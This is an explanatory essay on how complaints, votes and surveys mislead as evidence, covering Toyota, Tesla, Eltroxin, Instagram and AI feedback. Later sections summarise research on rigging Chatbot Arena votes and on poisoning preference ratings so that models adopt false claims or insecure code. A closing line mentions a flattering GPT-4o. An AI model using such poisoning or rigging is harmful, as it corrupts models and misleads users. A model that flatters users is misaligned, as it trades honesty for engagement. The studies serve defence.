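NHTSA found 110 detailed complaints about Toyota Camrys from model years 1998 to 2001, which mostly had cable throttles, and 544 about those from 2002 to 2006, which had electronic throttles. The difference seemed to implicate the electronic throttle, but the totals were not adjusted for the number of cars sold, their time on the road or the news coverage each group had received. In 69% of the complaints about the newer cars, the driver reported braking at low speed, the pattern NHTSA associated with pedal mistakes.

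A car's design can still be partly to blame for a driver's mistake. NHTSA's testers noticed that the accelerator in the 2002 Camry took about as much effort to press as the brake, and speculated that this might make the two harder to tell apart by feel. The National Academies considered NHTSA's explanation of the low-speed incidents valid, but warned that the agency should still look for design features that make pedal mistakes more likely.

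### What NHTSA and NASA could establish

Crash recorders gave NHTSA evidence that did not depend on drivers' memories. In 2010 the agency investigated 58 Camry crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It excluded six because they lacked usable data and 12 because they did not resemble unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, one involved a pedal trapped by a floor mat, and NHTSA attributed the other 39 to drivers' pedal mistakes.

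The recorders showed no braking in 29 of those 39 crashes, and braking only in the last second or at the moment of impact in six more. They showed steady or increasing pressure on the accelerator in 35 of the 39. The braking data are better evidence, because the accelerator reading came from the electronic system under suspicion. But the 58 crashes were not a random sample of complaints, so the results do not show what share of all complaints came from pedal mistakes.

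Congress had asked whether electronics could be to blame, so NHTSA also commissioned NASA engineers to examine the Camry's throttle system. They analysed the software, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and tested parts from cars whose owners had complained. They found that the throttle could, in theory, open wide without the driver's command if two faults in the pedal sensors together imitated a normal signal, or if the software failed and the backup processor did not detect it.

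Repair records were evidence against the sensor explanation. Two faults would have to match very precisely to go unnoticed, so single faults, which trigger a warning code, should be far more common. If double faults were causing runaway cars, dealers should have been repairing large numbers of pedals for single faults. NASA found fewer relevant warranty repairs than complaints of powerful acceleration.

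That argument doesn't rule out the software failure, which could occur without leaving a warning code. NASA's engineers found no software fault that would cause runaway acceleration, but they said no practical amount of testing could guarantee that none existed. The software's tasks all shared one large area of memory, which prevented some automated checks. The engineers concluded in 2011 that the electronics were not a likely cause of the complaints.

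Transport secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying in a statement quoted by IEEE Spectrum, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies objected that the study had covered few vehicles and components and that Toyota had heavily influenced it.

The National Academies supported NHTSA's decision to close its investigation of the electronics. They also judged that complaints were enough to reveal the increase in high-speed acceleration and help investigators identify the floor mats as a cause. Warranty records would be unlikely to reveal a trapped pedal, since a misplaced mat leaves no broken part for a dealer to replace.

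### The verdict and the settlement

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, which injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that memory corruption could disable the software task controlling the throttle and leave the throttle open. He said Toyota's safeguards would not reliably detect this. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

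Barr's testimony addressed the possibility that NASA had not been able to rule out. It made LaHood's statement look overconfident, but it did not show how often the failure occurred. The jury had to decide whether a defect had probably caused one crash, so its verdict helps little in judging thousands of other complaints.

The evidence that Toyota misled people about mats and pedals is much stronger. The Department of Transportation reports that the company paid nearly $33 million in civil penalties after investigations into whether it had told NHTSA about these defects promptly. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a federal criminal investigation, and admitted misleading consumers about both problems. It had told them its floor-mat recall addressed the root cause, although it knew other models had similar problems. Dismissing the complaints as hysteria would therefore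 have meant missing two defects, even if most of the low-speed incidents were pedal mistakes.

### How publicity produces complaints

van Hunsel (2009) describes notoriety bias, the effect of publicity on reporting, in drug monitoring, where a safety alert can increase reports of the reaction it warns about.

Publicity can remind people of old events. An owner whose car lurched forward two years ago may report it only after seeing a similar crash on television. Others may learn from news coverage that NHTSA accepts complaints. In both cases, the extra complaints may describe real faults that the agency should have heard about earlier.

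Publicity can also make people blame a product for problems it did not cause. A patient who has had headaches for years may connect them with a new medication, and a driver who had blamed a lurch on his own clumsiness may start to suspect the electronics. Expecting a side effect can even produce the symptom, which researchers call a nocebo effect. People who are suing, or considering it, may also complain because they want an official record of the incident.

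In the 1980s, the Audi 5000 showed how these causes can combine. NHTSA received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 Audi 5000s produced, compared with an average of 28 for all vehicles. According to the National Academies, media attention, including a 1986 broadcast of *60 Minutes* called "Out of Control", contributed to the high rate. Investigators attributed the accelerations to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, but they also found an unfamiliar pedal layout and a faulty device that made the engine surge. They suspected that the surges had startled some drivers into making the mistake.

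### New thyroid tablets in New Zealand

The effect of news coverage is easier to measure in the case of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet that tens of thousands of New Zealanders took. In 2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, kept the active ingredient but changed the inactive ones, and replaced a small yellow tablet with a larger white one.

New Zealand's Centre for Adverse Reactions Monitoring (CARM) had received 14 reports about thyroxine, the active ingredient in Eltroxin, since 1973. CARM's *The Eltroxin formulation change* counts 663 reports about the new tablets between October 2007 and the end of August 2008. Of these, 41 came before newspaper and television coverage began around mid-June. Reports rose from about five a month before the coverage to about 250 a month afterwards.

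In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after. The median number of daily reports rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story, from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and from 12 to 15.5 after the third. The third increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also tracked seven symptoms that the stories had mentioned. After the first story, reports of these symptoms rose more sharply than reports overall. After the second, only reports of symptoms named on television rose significantly. This is good evidence that the stories influenced what people reported, although a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. For example, pharmacies were running out of the old tablets, and broadcasters may have chosen symptoms that were already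 becoming more common.

A later study, *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found a similar pattern after New Zealand switched patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Reports rose by about 73 a month with the television coverage, which had a much stronger effect than print. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television bulletins had mentioned, also rose.

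CARM still believed there was a real problem with Eltroxin. Patients described their symptoms in their own words rather than phrases from the news. In 92 reports, patients improved after stopping the new tablets, and in 30, symptoms returned when patients took the tablets again. These patients knew which tablets they were taking, so expectation could explain some of the recoveries and relapses. Expectation less convincingly explains the few reports with blood tests showing too little thyroid hormone.

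The 41 early reports also deserve more attention than the hundreds that followed. Before the main coverage, reports were already arriving at five a month, far more than one every two or three years. Television could not have prompted these early reports, though the change in the tablet's appearance may have prompted some of them.

Evidence from Israel suggests the same thing. Eltroxin's composition changed there in 2011, and health professionals began hearing about symptoms, mostly related to hormone imbalance, before they knew of the change. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* explains that they did not connect the symptoms with the tablets. Some patients probably needed a different dose of the new tablets, but publicity accounted for much of the surge in New Zealand.

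### Sudden braking in Teslas

Publicity can also affect complaints about automated systems. Some Teslas slowed suddenly for hazards that did not exist, which drivers call phantom braking. The Washington Post reported in early February 2022 that complaints were rising, and they then rose much faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) gives the totals, from which the weekly rates follow:

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Average per week |
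|---|---|---|
| 22 months up to about November 2021 | 34 | 0.4 |
| Three months before the article | 107 | 8 |
| Two weeks after the article | About 250 | 125 |

The jump in complaints after the article is too sudden for the cars alone to explain. But complaints had already increased about twentyfold before the article appeared. In 2021 Tesla had stopped using radar in these cars and relied on cameras instead, which may have caused more false alarms. That autumn it had recalled some driver-assistance software because of phantom braking, and news of the recall could have prompted complaints. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) notes that complaints rose after each of these events, so the totals don't show how much of the increase came from a worse product and how much from greater awareness.

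NHTSA had 354 complaints on file when it opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, and 758 by 4 May. When it closed the case in June 2026, its *ODI Resume* (2026) listed 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, with no crashes or injuries in the final count. After allowing for overlap, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, so fewer than one in 20 had reached it as a complaint. Even with the publicity, complaints to NHTSA greatly understated how often drivers experienced the problem.

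NHTSA closed the case because it considered the hazard low and because incidents had fallen after Tesla updated its software in 2022. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. The update probably helped, but complaints can also fall when news coverage stops or drivers get used to a fault. The cars' records of sudden braking, if Tesla kept them, would be a better test of the update than complaint counts.

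### How to test a surge

An investigator can start by sorting complaints by the date of the event instead of the date of the report. Suppose a fault affects 100 owners every month and 5 of them complain right away. After a news story, 20 of that month's 100 complain, and so do 10% of the 1,140 owners who had stayed silent over the previous year. The agency receives 134 complaints that month instead of 5, although the fault has not become more common.

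The surge nearly disappears when complaints are sorted by the date of the event. The month of the story then has 20 complaints, compared with an average of 14.5 for each of the previous 12 months. A small increase remains because people affected during the month of the story were more likely to complain. In practice, people also forget or misdate older events, which can make a steady fault look as if it is getting worse.

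The content of the complaints can also help show whether publicity is driving a surge. If it is, symptoms named in the coverage should increase more than other symptoms, as they did with Eltroxin. But journalists often name a symptom because many people have it, so this pattern does not prove that the coverage suggested the symptom to people. Complaints are more persuasive evidence of a real fault when they include a detail that was not publicised, such as a particular warning light that appeared before the fault.

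Comparing the number of reports about different products requires knowing how many people used each one and for how long. Medsafe (2009), New Zealand's medicines regulator, recorded 1,384 reports about Eltroxin by the end of 2008, but only nine and five about two other brands of the same hormone. However, New Zealand approved two alternative brands for distribution only in October 2008. Comparing reports about Eltroxin across regions avoids part of this problem. Auckland, where local media paid less attention to Eltroxin, had about 31% of New Zealand's population but only 16% of the reports.

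Investigators can also compare groups of people who report. Van Hunsel, Passier and van Grootheest found that reports from patients peaked after a Dutch television programme about statins, which lower cholesterol, but reports from health professionals did not. Patients may have been reporting reactions they had previously kept to themselves, or blaming statins for unrelated aches. The comparison shows that the programme affected who reported, but it does not establish which explanation is right.

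Physical records are usually the best check on an individual complaint, provided they cover the suspected fault. A crash recorder can show whether a driver braked, and a blood test can show whether a patient lacked thyroid hormone. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is the stored conversation. If, after a news story, thousands of users complain that an assistant has started giving dangerous advice, the developer can check when their conversations took place and what the assistant said. It can also put the same questions to the current and previous versions, which would show whether the assistant had changed, but not how many people had acted on the advice.

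An investigator who knows about notoriety bias may be too quick to dismiss a surge in complaints that follows publicity. In late 2009, after the San Diego crash and Toyota's second floor-mat recall, NHTSA noticed complaints that an accelerator was hard to press or slow to return. These described a different fault from a pedal trapped by a floor mat, which stays down, but they could easily have been mistaken for anxious owners repeating the news. Toyota traced the complaints to excessive friction in a pedal part and issued a recall in January 2010.

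## False, coordinated and strategic complaints

News coverage can produce a surge of complaints that nobody planned, but some people gather or invent complaints because they want a particular result. In September 2019 Brian Sparks, an independent investor in California, asked NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013, claiming that the cars accelerated by themselves. The following January he told CNBC that he was shorting Tesla's stock, according to Talking Biz News. A short-seller borrows shares, sells them and profits if he can buy them back later for less, so a recall might have made Sparks money.

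### The short-seller's petition

Sparks (2019), in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, used complaints that owners had already sent to NHTSA. He counted 109 reports of unintended acceleration in Teslas, or 14.4 for every 100,000 vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one car in use for one year). The rate for a group of other makers' cars was about one per 100,000.

He used a denominator, which many people who cite complaints do not. But he chose the comparison cars himself, and he compared complaints rather than malfunctions. Slashdot's *127 Tesla Owners Complain The Cars Accelerate On Their Own* (2020) reports an expert's remark that Tesla owners talk to one another online, which could affect how many complain.

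When NHTSA began its review on 13 January 2020, it listed 127 complaints that Sparks had cited. By 21 February he had found 70 more incidents that owners had reported since the review began. The first 127 complaints had taken years to accumulate, so news of the petition probably prompted many of the new ones, much as the recalls prompted complaints about Toyota. His final total was 232, including 203 that reported crashes.

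Tesla, which had its own financial interest in the dispute, called the petition "completely false" and pointed out that a short-seller had filed it. The Associated Press (2020) reported that Tesla also said the car had driven as designed in every case where the company had the data.

NHTSA settled the matter mainly with records from the cars (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2021). Its investigators reviewed 217 crashes, including 14 they had added, and obtained vehicle logs, crash-recorder data or video for 118. In 97% of the relevant crashes with data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% the driver had not braked, and in the rest the driver had braked less than a second before impact. They also requested repair histories for 204 of the cars and found only two with faults in the relevant parts, neither of which had caused acceleration.

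NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021, concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. A fast-growing make has many new drivers, which may explain part of the high complaint rate Sparks found.

One complaint described a parked, empty Tesla that rolled down a driveway, then did so twice more after the owner put it back. Sparks presented it as the first case in which nobody could accuse the driver of pressing the accelerator. The log showed that the motors were off each time. The driveway was steep and covered in fresh snow, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid. The owner had no obvious reason to lie and had reported a real event, but it was not evidence of the defect.

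NHTSA had no log data for 99 of the 217 crashes, and the accelerator readings came from the electronics under suspicion, as they had with Toyota. Tesla's crash reports for the Model 3 also mistakenly showed speeding up as slowing down. Ronald Belt relied on those reversed figures in a paper that blamed a faulty brake-light switch, and Sparks sent the paper to NHTSA. The investigators found the error by comparing the figures with the car's recorded speed.

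In March 2026, NHTSA rejected another petition, which argued that Tesla's controls make pedal mistakes more likely. According to Claims Journal (2026), the petition covered about 2.26 million cars, and the agency found no evidence of a defect.

NHTSA did not discuss Sparks's short position in its 2021 decision, and it did not need to, because the logs would have shown the same pedal positions whoever had filed the petition. A petitioner's motive is a good reason to check the choices he made himself, such as which cars to compare, but it does not show whether his claims are true. In the GM case, the expert who found the defect was working for a plaintiff's lawyer, so his client also stood to gain from the finding.

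### Fabrication, campaigns, silence and rivals

People use "fake complaints" for several practices that affect the evidence differently:

| Practice | Did the reported events happen? | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reports | No | Adds reports of harm that did not occur |
| Sincere reports organised by a campaign | Yes, as far as the senders know | Raises the share of people who report |
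| Confidential settlements and paid praise | Harm may have happened, but others do not hear of it | Removes complaints or adds approval |
| Complaints by competitors | Sometimes | Adds reports from people with expertise and a motive |

Sparks's petition belongs in the second row, and as far as anyone can tell, so do most of the posts demanding GPT-4o's return. When 1,000 people send a regulator the same letter, they may still be sincere, but the regulator has one description of the problem that 1,000 people support, rather than 1,000 independent descriptions.

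Strategic silence is harder to detect because there is no complaint to check. Suppose a product does minor harm to 1,000 people and severe harm to ten. If 2% of the first group and half of the second complain, the regulator receives 25 complaints. If the company first settles confidentially with four of the five severely harmed people who would have complained, the total falls only to 21, but complaints about severe harm fall from five to one. Paid reviews distort ratings by adding undeserved praise.

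A competitor may exaggerate, but it may also understand the product better than most customers do and be able to demonstrate a fault. If the competitor publishes a question that makes an assistant give a dangerous answer, anyone with access to the same version can ask the same question.

### Votes on public leaderboards

People can manipulate feedback on AI models through votes as well as complaints. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. Such rankings affect which models people use and which companies get publicity and funding, so developers have a reason to want to rank high.

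The usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, gives each AI model a score that predicts how often it will win:

**chance that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)**

Here a and b are the two models' scores. If the scores are equal, each model has a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 0.2 has a predicted 55% chance. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between B and C can lower B's score and so move A above B.

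Rankings of closely matched models can be wrong without any dishonesty, because very few votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change the top of a ranking. It also describes an earlier study of careless voters, in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

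Deliberate manipulation is more efficient. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated it using records of about 1.7 million real votes. They found that voters can often work out which model wrote an anonymous answer, and that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes and about 206,000 conversations, because the site chooses the models and the favoured one seldom appears.

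*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rigging a model's rank takes less effort when dishonest voters also vote on comparisons between other models. In its simulations, hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. People could vote dishonestly, choose questions that suit one model, or enter extra models that change the comparison. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and combining methods could raise one by 45. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes, a tenth of the total, and the largest gains required many of them. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000.

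A campaigner can favour a model without voting dishonestly by choosing questions that suit it. If the model is much better than its rivals at Amharic, the campaigner can ask every question in Amharic and vote for the better answer. An Ethiopian student asking for homework help in Amharic would produce the same votes.

All three teams worked on copies of past votes, so they showed what manipulation could do, not how often it happens. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a careful attempt would look like ordinary voting. The site already blocked bots and looked for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and more tests for bots. Min and colleagues tried several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Fleisig and colleagues proposed safeguards against each of their methods.

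### A hundred dishonest ratings among 10,000

Dishonest ratings can also change a model itself if its developer trains on them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that corrupting 1 to 5% of a preference dataset could make a model write favourably or unfavourably about a chosen subject. But the attacker in that study could insert their own text into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do.

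In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. They trained small open models on the attacker's ratings mixed with ordinary feedback. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, a model chose the false claim over the correct answer in 5% of two-option questions. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious, it did so in up to 65%.

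In this experiment, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of all ratings, as Williams and colleagues had suspected it might. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues think this happened because the malicious ratings all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to counteract them.

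The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually reverted to what it had learned before, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. The exception was insecure code. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, 60% of the model's answers contained code with a particular security weakness. The researchers suspect that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit through ratings than to teach it a new fact.

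These results do not show that one person could do the same to ChatGPT or Claude, because the models were small and the simulated developer trained on every rating without checking it. Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing feedback before training on it, but they did not test any defence.

### Complaints written by machine

The experiments on votes and ratings did not cover written complaints, which a language model can produce in seconds. A false report of a security flaw is especially time-consuming because it may look technical and convincing, and an engineer has to try to reproduce the flaw before dismissing it.

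Suppose a software team receives 20 such reports a month, ten of them correct, and spends two hours checking each. If somebody sends another 180 machine-written reports of flaws that do not exist, checking everything would take 400 hours instead of 40. If the team still has only 40 hours and picks reports at random, it will find one real flaw on average instead of ten, even if it believes none of the false reports.

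A regulator would face a similar problem. NHTSA's lone screener already had less than a minute for each complaint, and false complaints would have left him even less. He might also have preferred the false complaints, because many genuine ones were vague and a language model can supply details such as dates, speeds and warning lights.

Rejecting every complaint that seems machine-written would be a poor remedy, because an honest person may use a chatbot to write in a second language or to organize a confused account. Invented details are a better sign of fabrication than polished prose, and reviewers can check details against other records.

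### What the defences cost honest reporters

**Identity checks** make it harder to pretend to be many people. Huang and colleagues considered logins the most effective way to raise the cost of fake accounts, but warned that people may behave differently when they aren't anonymous. An employee who would have reported an employer may stay silent, and a user's relative who has no account can't report at all.

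NHTSA handled Sparks's September 2019 letter sensibly. It did not accept the letter as a valid petition because he had not supplied his name and address. But it later included the letter's information in its analysis, since anyone could check the complaints he cited.

**Matching reports to logs** is the best way to test an individual claim, provided that missing logs do not count against the person who complained. If NHTSA had ignored every crash without data, it would have discarded 46% of the crashes it reviewed. For an AI assistant, the same rule would exclude complaints from people who had deleted their conversations.

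The company also usually controls the logs. A Florida owner complained that Tesla had given two accounts of the same crash, with top speeds of 20 and then 14 miles per hour. An outside investigator can check that complaint if they can read the original record, as NHTSA did for many of the other crashes.

Logs are less useful against dishonest ratings. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, every answer the attacker rated came from the model, so all the ratings would have passed a check that the conversation took place. A reviewer would have had to read the prompts and notice that they were strange.

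**Rate limits** cap how many votes or reports each account can send. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on the behaviour of ordinary users, such as their median number of queries. By definition, a cap at the median would restrict nearly half of honest users. It would also block a support group that submits reports for many families, since its submissions resemble a flood of false reports from a single source. A cap would do little against an attack that needs only 100 ratings, especially if the attacker spreads them out over time.

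**Weighting by source** gives more influence to people the developer or regulator trusts. That can save time, but an honest expert may not have seen the problem. A regulator that trusted GM's engineers over car owners would have discounted the woman who precisely described the ignition fault in 2005.

Some systems assign trust automatically by looking for unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues tested one that assumes honest users prefer similar models. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their favoured model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking helped catch them, but it also misinformed other readers.

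Even an accurate detector can flag more honest users than manipulators. Huang and colleagues set theirs to flag about 1% of honest users by mistake. At that rate, a detector that caught 90 of 100 manipulators on a site with 10,000 honest users would also flag about 100 honest users. Those wrongly flagged would tend to be people with unusual needs, such as a student who writes in Amharic. A site can limit the damage by holding flagged votes for review instead of deleting them.

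## Instagram: engagement figures, user reports and internal surveys

Dishonest votes and organised complaints are possible because people choose whether to send feedback. A company can avoid much of this problem by picking users at random and asking what has happened to them. Meta surveyed Instagram users this way in the summer of 2021, and about 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week.

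Meta's other evidence gave a much milder impression. Its engagement figures measured how long people stayed, how often they returned, and how much they liked, commented and shared. The company also counted the posts that users reported and estimated how much of the content people viewed broke its rules.

### The BEEF survey

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's user-safety work from 2009 to 2015. His daughter and her friends then began to receive unwanted sexual advances on social media, and in 2019 he returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that the company's public figures grossly understated what its researchers were finding.

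The team drew up a list of 22 problems, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), from the interviews, user reports, app-store reviews and other feedback it already had. The slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, describe the survey:

1. Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, a random sample of users each answered questions about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random.
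2. For each problem, they could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had not happened.
3. If someone had experienced any of the five, the survey picked one and asked where it had happened, how often, who was responsible and what the person did about it.
4. The survey then asked for the person's age. People who had experienced none of the five went straight to this question.

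The option for older incidents came from an earlier Meta survey called TRIPS. According to internal pages in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023), the option was meant to reduce over-reporting. People asked only about the last week may say yes because they want to mention an older incident.

*7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, a campaign group that obtained the survey, gives the sample as almost 240,000 users, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives 270,000 responses. On the lower figure, roughly 55,000 people would have answered each question, so chance alone can't explain the main results. Among users of all ages, 25.3% had seen hate in the past week, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm content. The rate of sexual advances was only slightly higher for young teenagers than for everyone else, though an advance to a 13-year-old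 is much more serious.

The first figure Béjar sent to Meta's leaders was too high. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. The table the researchers had given him covered only people with at least one bad experience. In Instagram's slides, that group made up 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds, so the share of the whole age group works out to 13.2% (24.4% of 54.1%). This matches the corrected figure Béjar used in a later email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and in his testimony.

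### Few reports, and fewer removals

Béjar also wrote in his email that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week, that 1% of those people had reported it, and that Instagram had removed the content after 2% of the reports. Out of a million users, that would mean 510,000 people with such an experience, 5,100 reports and about 100 removals.

The 22 problems included seeing too many adverts, the app crashing and trouble posting a photo, and users don't report a crash to get someone's post deleted. The 1% is therefore not the reporting rate for sexual advances, which may well be higher. Including such problems raises the 51%, but that figure also leaves out people who had experienced only problems other than the five they were asked about.

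A survey described in Platformer's *The child safety problem on platforms is worse than we knew* seems to contradict Béjar's 1%. Among 9- to 17-year-olds who had had a sexual interaction online, 83% said they had reported, blocked or muted the other person. But that figure combines three responses, and BEEF also found that the most common response was blocking or muting. Blocking someone stops their messages, but Instagram doesn't learn what was wrong. Béjar points out that unless the company asks, it can't distinguish a user who blocked a predator from one who blocked an annoying friend for a day.

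Many of the reports that users do file concern minor matters. In late 2012, 13- and 14-year-olds on Facebook reported photos about 722,000 times, according to slides that Béjar released. In 71% of these reports, they only wanted to remove a tag with their own name or mark the photo as spam. They described the photo as harmful in 18,642 cases, or 2.6%. A count of reports would therefore have included many unflattering pictures and missed most of the harassment.

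The removal rate is low partly because Meta's rules allow much of what people report. Béjar testified that by 2015 his team knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported on Facebook did not break the rules. When his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her but was allowed. Even a vulgar sexual message to a child did not necessarily break the rules, according to Fortune (2023). A reviewer could apply the rules correctly to every report and still not address most of the distress. Meta's difficult reporting forms presumably also kept some people from complaining, but easier forms would not have changed what the rules allowed.

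### How a tiny percentage of views can reach a quarter of users

Meta prefers to judge its platforms by prevalence, the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. Social Media Today describes a complaint by 33 states that accuses Meta of misleading the public with this figure. Meta had said that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on its platforms were of hate speech. In Meta's own TRIPS survey, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

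Both numbers can be right, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of users. Suppose each user views 1,000 posts a week and 10 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech. The average user then sees one such post a week, and if these views were spread randomly among users, 63% would see at least one. The survey's 19.3% is therefore not too high to fit the published prevalence. It may be lower than 63% because some users see a lot of hate speech and most see none, or because people scroll past it without noticing.

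In the BEEF survey, 25.3% of users had seen hate in the past week, and CCDH reports that those users had seen it three to four times on average. At an average of 3.5, 1,000 survey users would have had about 886 encounters in total. For those to make up 0.1% of views, each of the 1,000 would have to view about 886 items a week, or 127 a day, which is quite possible on an app built for scrolling.

The same calculation works for sexual advances, most of which arrived in private messages. If 130 of 1,000 young teenagers received an average of 3.5 such messages in a week, the total would be 455. If all 1,000 teenagers also viewed 1,000 items each, they would have a million views between them. Even if every message broke the rules and counted as a view, prevalence would be below 0.05%, while 13% of the teenagers would have received a sexual advance.

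Prevalence is still useful for tracking total exposure to content that breaks the rules, but it doesn't measure how many people were exposed, and it leaves out everything the rules allow. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar asked what would follow if enforcing the rules dealt with only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people. The figure was hypothetical, and he wrote that nobody at the company knew what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism broke the rules. Researchers could find out by asking survey respondents to identify the post they had in mind and then checking whether it broke the rules. The TRIPS team had planned to link survey answers to specific content, which would have made this possible.

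### Meta's objections to its own surveys

Meta has argued that its surveys are weaker evidence than they appear. In a March 2025 deposition, Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" when asked about the finding that 19% of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the figure came from users' answers and not from a review of posts, according to Tech Digest.

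Stone's distinction is correct, but it matters more for some questions than others. A reviewer can decide whether a picture contains nudity, but only the person who received it knows whether it was unwanted. Reviewers are better placed than users to identify misinformation. BEEF asked people whether they had seen anything false or misleading, and someone who believed a false post would have answered no.

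The survey's wording is a weakness. It asked, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by afridaynews, reports Stone's objection that the survey was worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. One teenager might have counted an awkward compliment, and another only demands for naked photos. But clumsy flirting between classmates can't explain most of the answers, because respondents of all ages said that 93.8% of the advances came from people they did not know and only 2.1% from people they knew offline.

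Instagram also knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey. If the same share of young teenagers finished, and none of those who dropped out had received an advance, the rate would fall from 13% to about 9%, which would still be alarming. The 13% could also be too low, because people with a bad experience had to answer more questions before the one about age, so more of them may have given up. The slides don't give the share of invited users who never started, and people with something to complain about may have been keener to take part. Others may have been harassed so badly that they had already left Instagram.

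Results from different surveys are hard to compare for similar reasons. TIME (2025) reported on a survey by child advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram over six months. Meta disputed the survey as biased. Even if it was unbiased, the figure would not show that Instagram had become more dangerous since 2021, because the groups asked about a longer period and a broader set of experiences.

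Survey results are more reliable when two groups answer the same questions at the same time, since vague wording should inflate both results about equally. The BEEF survey did this with users of the normal app and a "holdout" group, whose version lacked changes that Instagram's teams had been making. Users of the normal app were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images or difficulty posting, and significantly more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The slides report no other significant differences.

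The holdout comparison is better evidence about Meta's safety work than the company's usual defence. When the states sued in 2023, Meta replied that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, WHDH reported, but a list of tools doesn't show whether they work. The comparison suggests that Instagram's changes helped with violent images and made little measurable difference to the other problems tested. It covers only work done up to mid-2021, so later tools may have worked better.

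### Engagement as a measure of benefit

BEEF indicates that Instagram's engagement figures would have been a poor way to detect some of the worst experiences. Respondents said that unwanted advances and contact from fake accounts did less than any other problem to discourage them from posting. Impersonation, trouble posting and losing access to an account did the most. A manager watching the number of posts would therefore notice a login fault sooner than an increase in sexual harassment. It is still reasonable to suspect that people who use a free product for hours every day get something out of it, and OpenAI made a similar inference from return visits when it chose the flattering version of GPT-4o.

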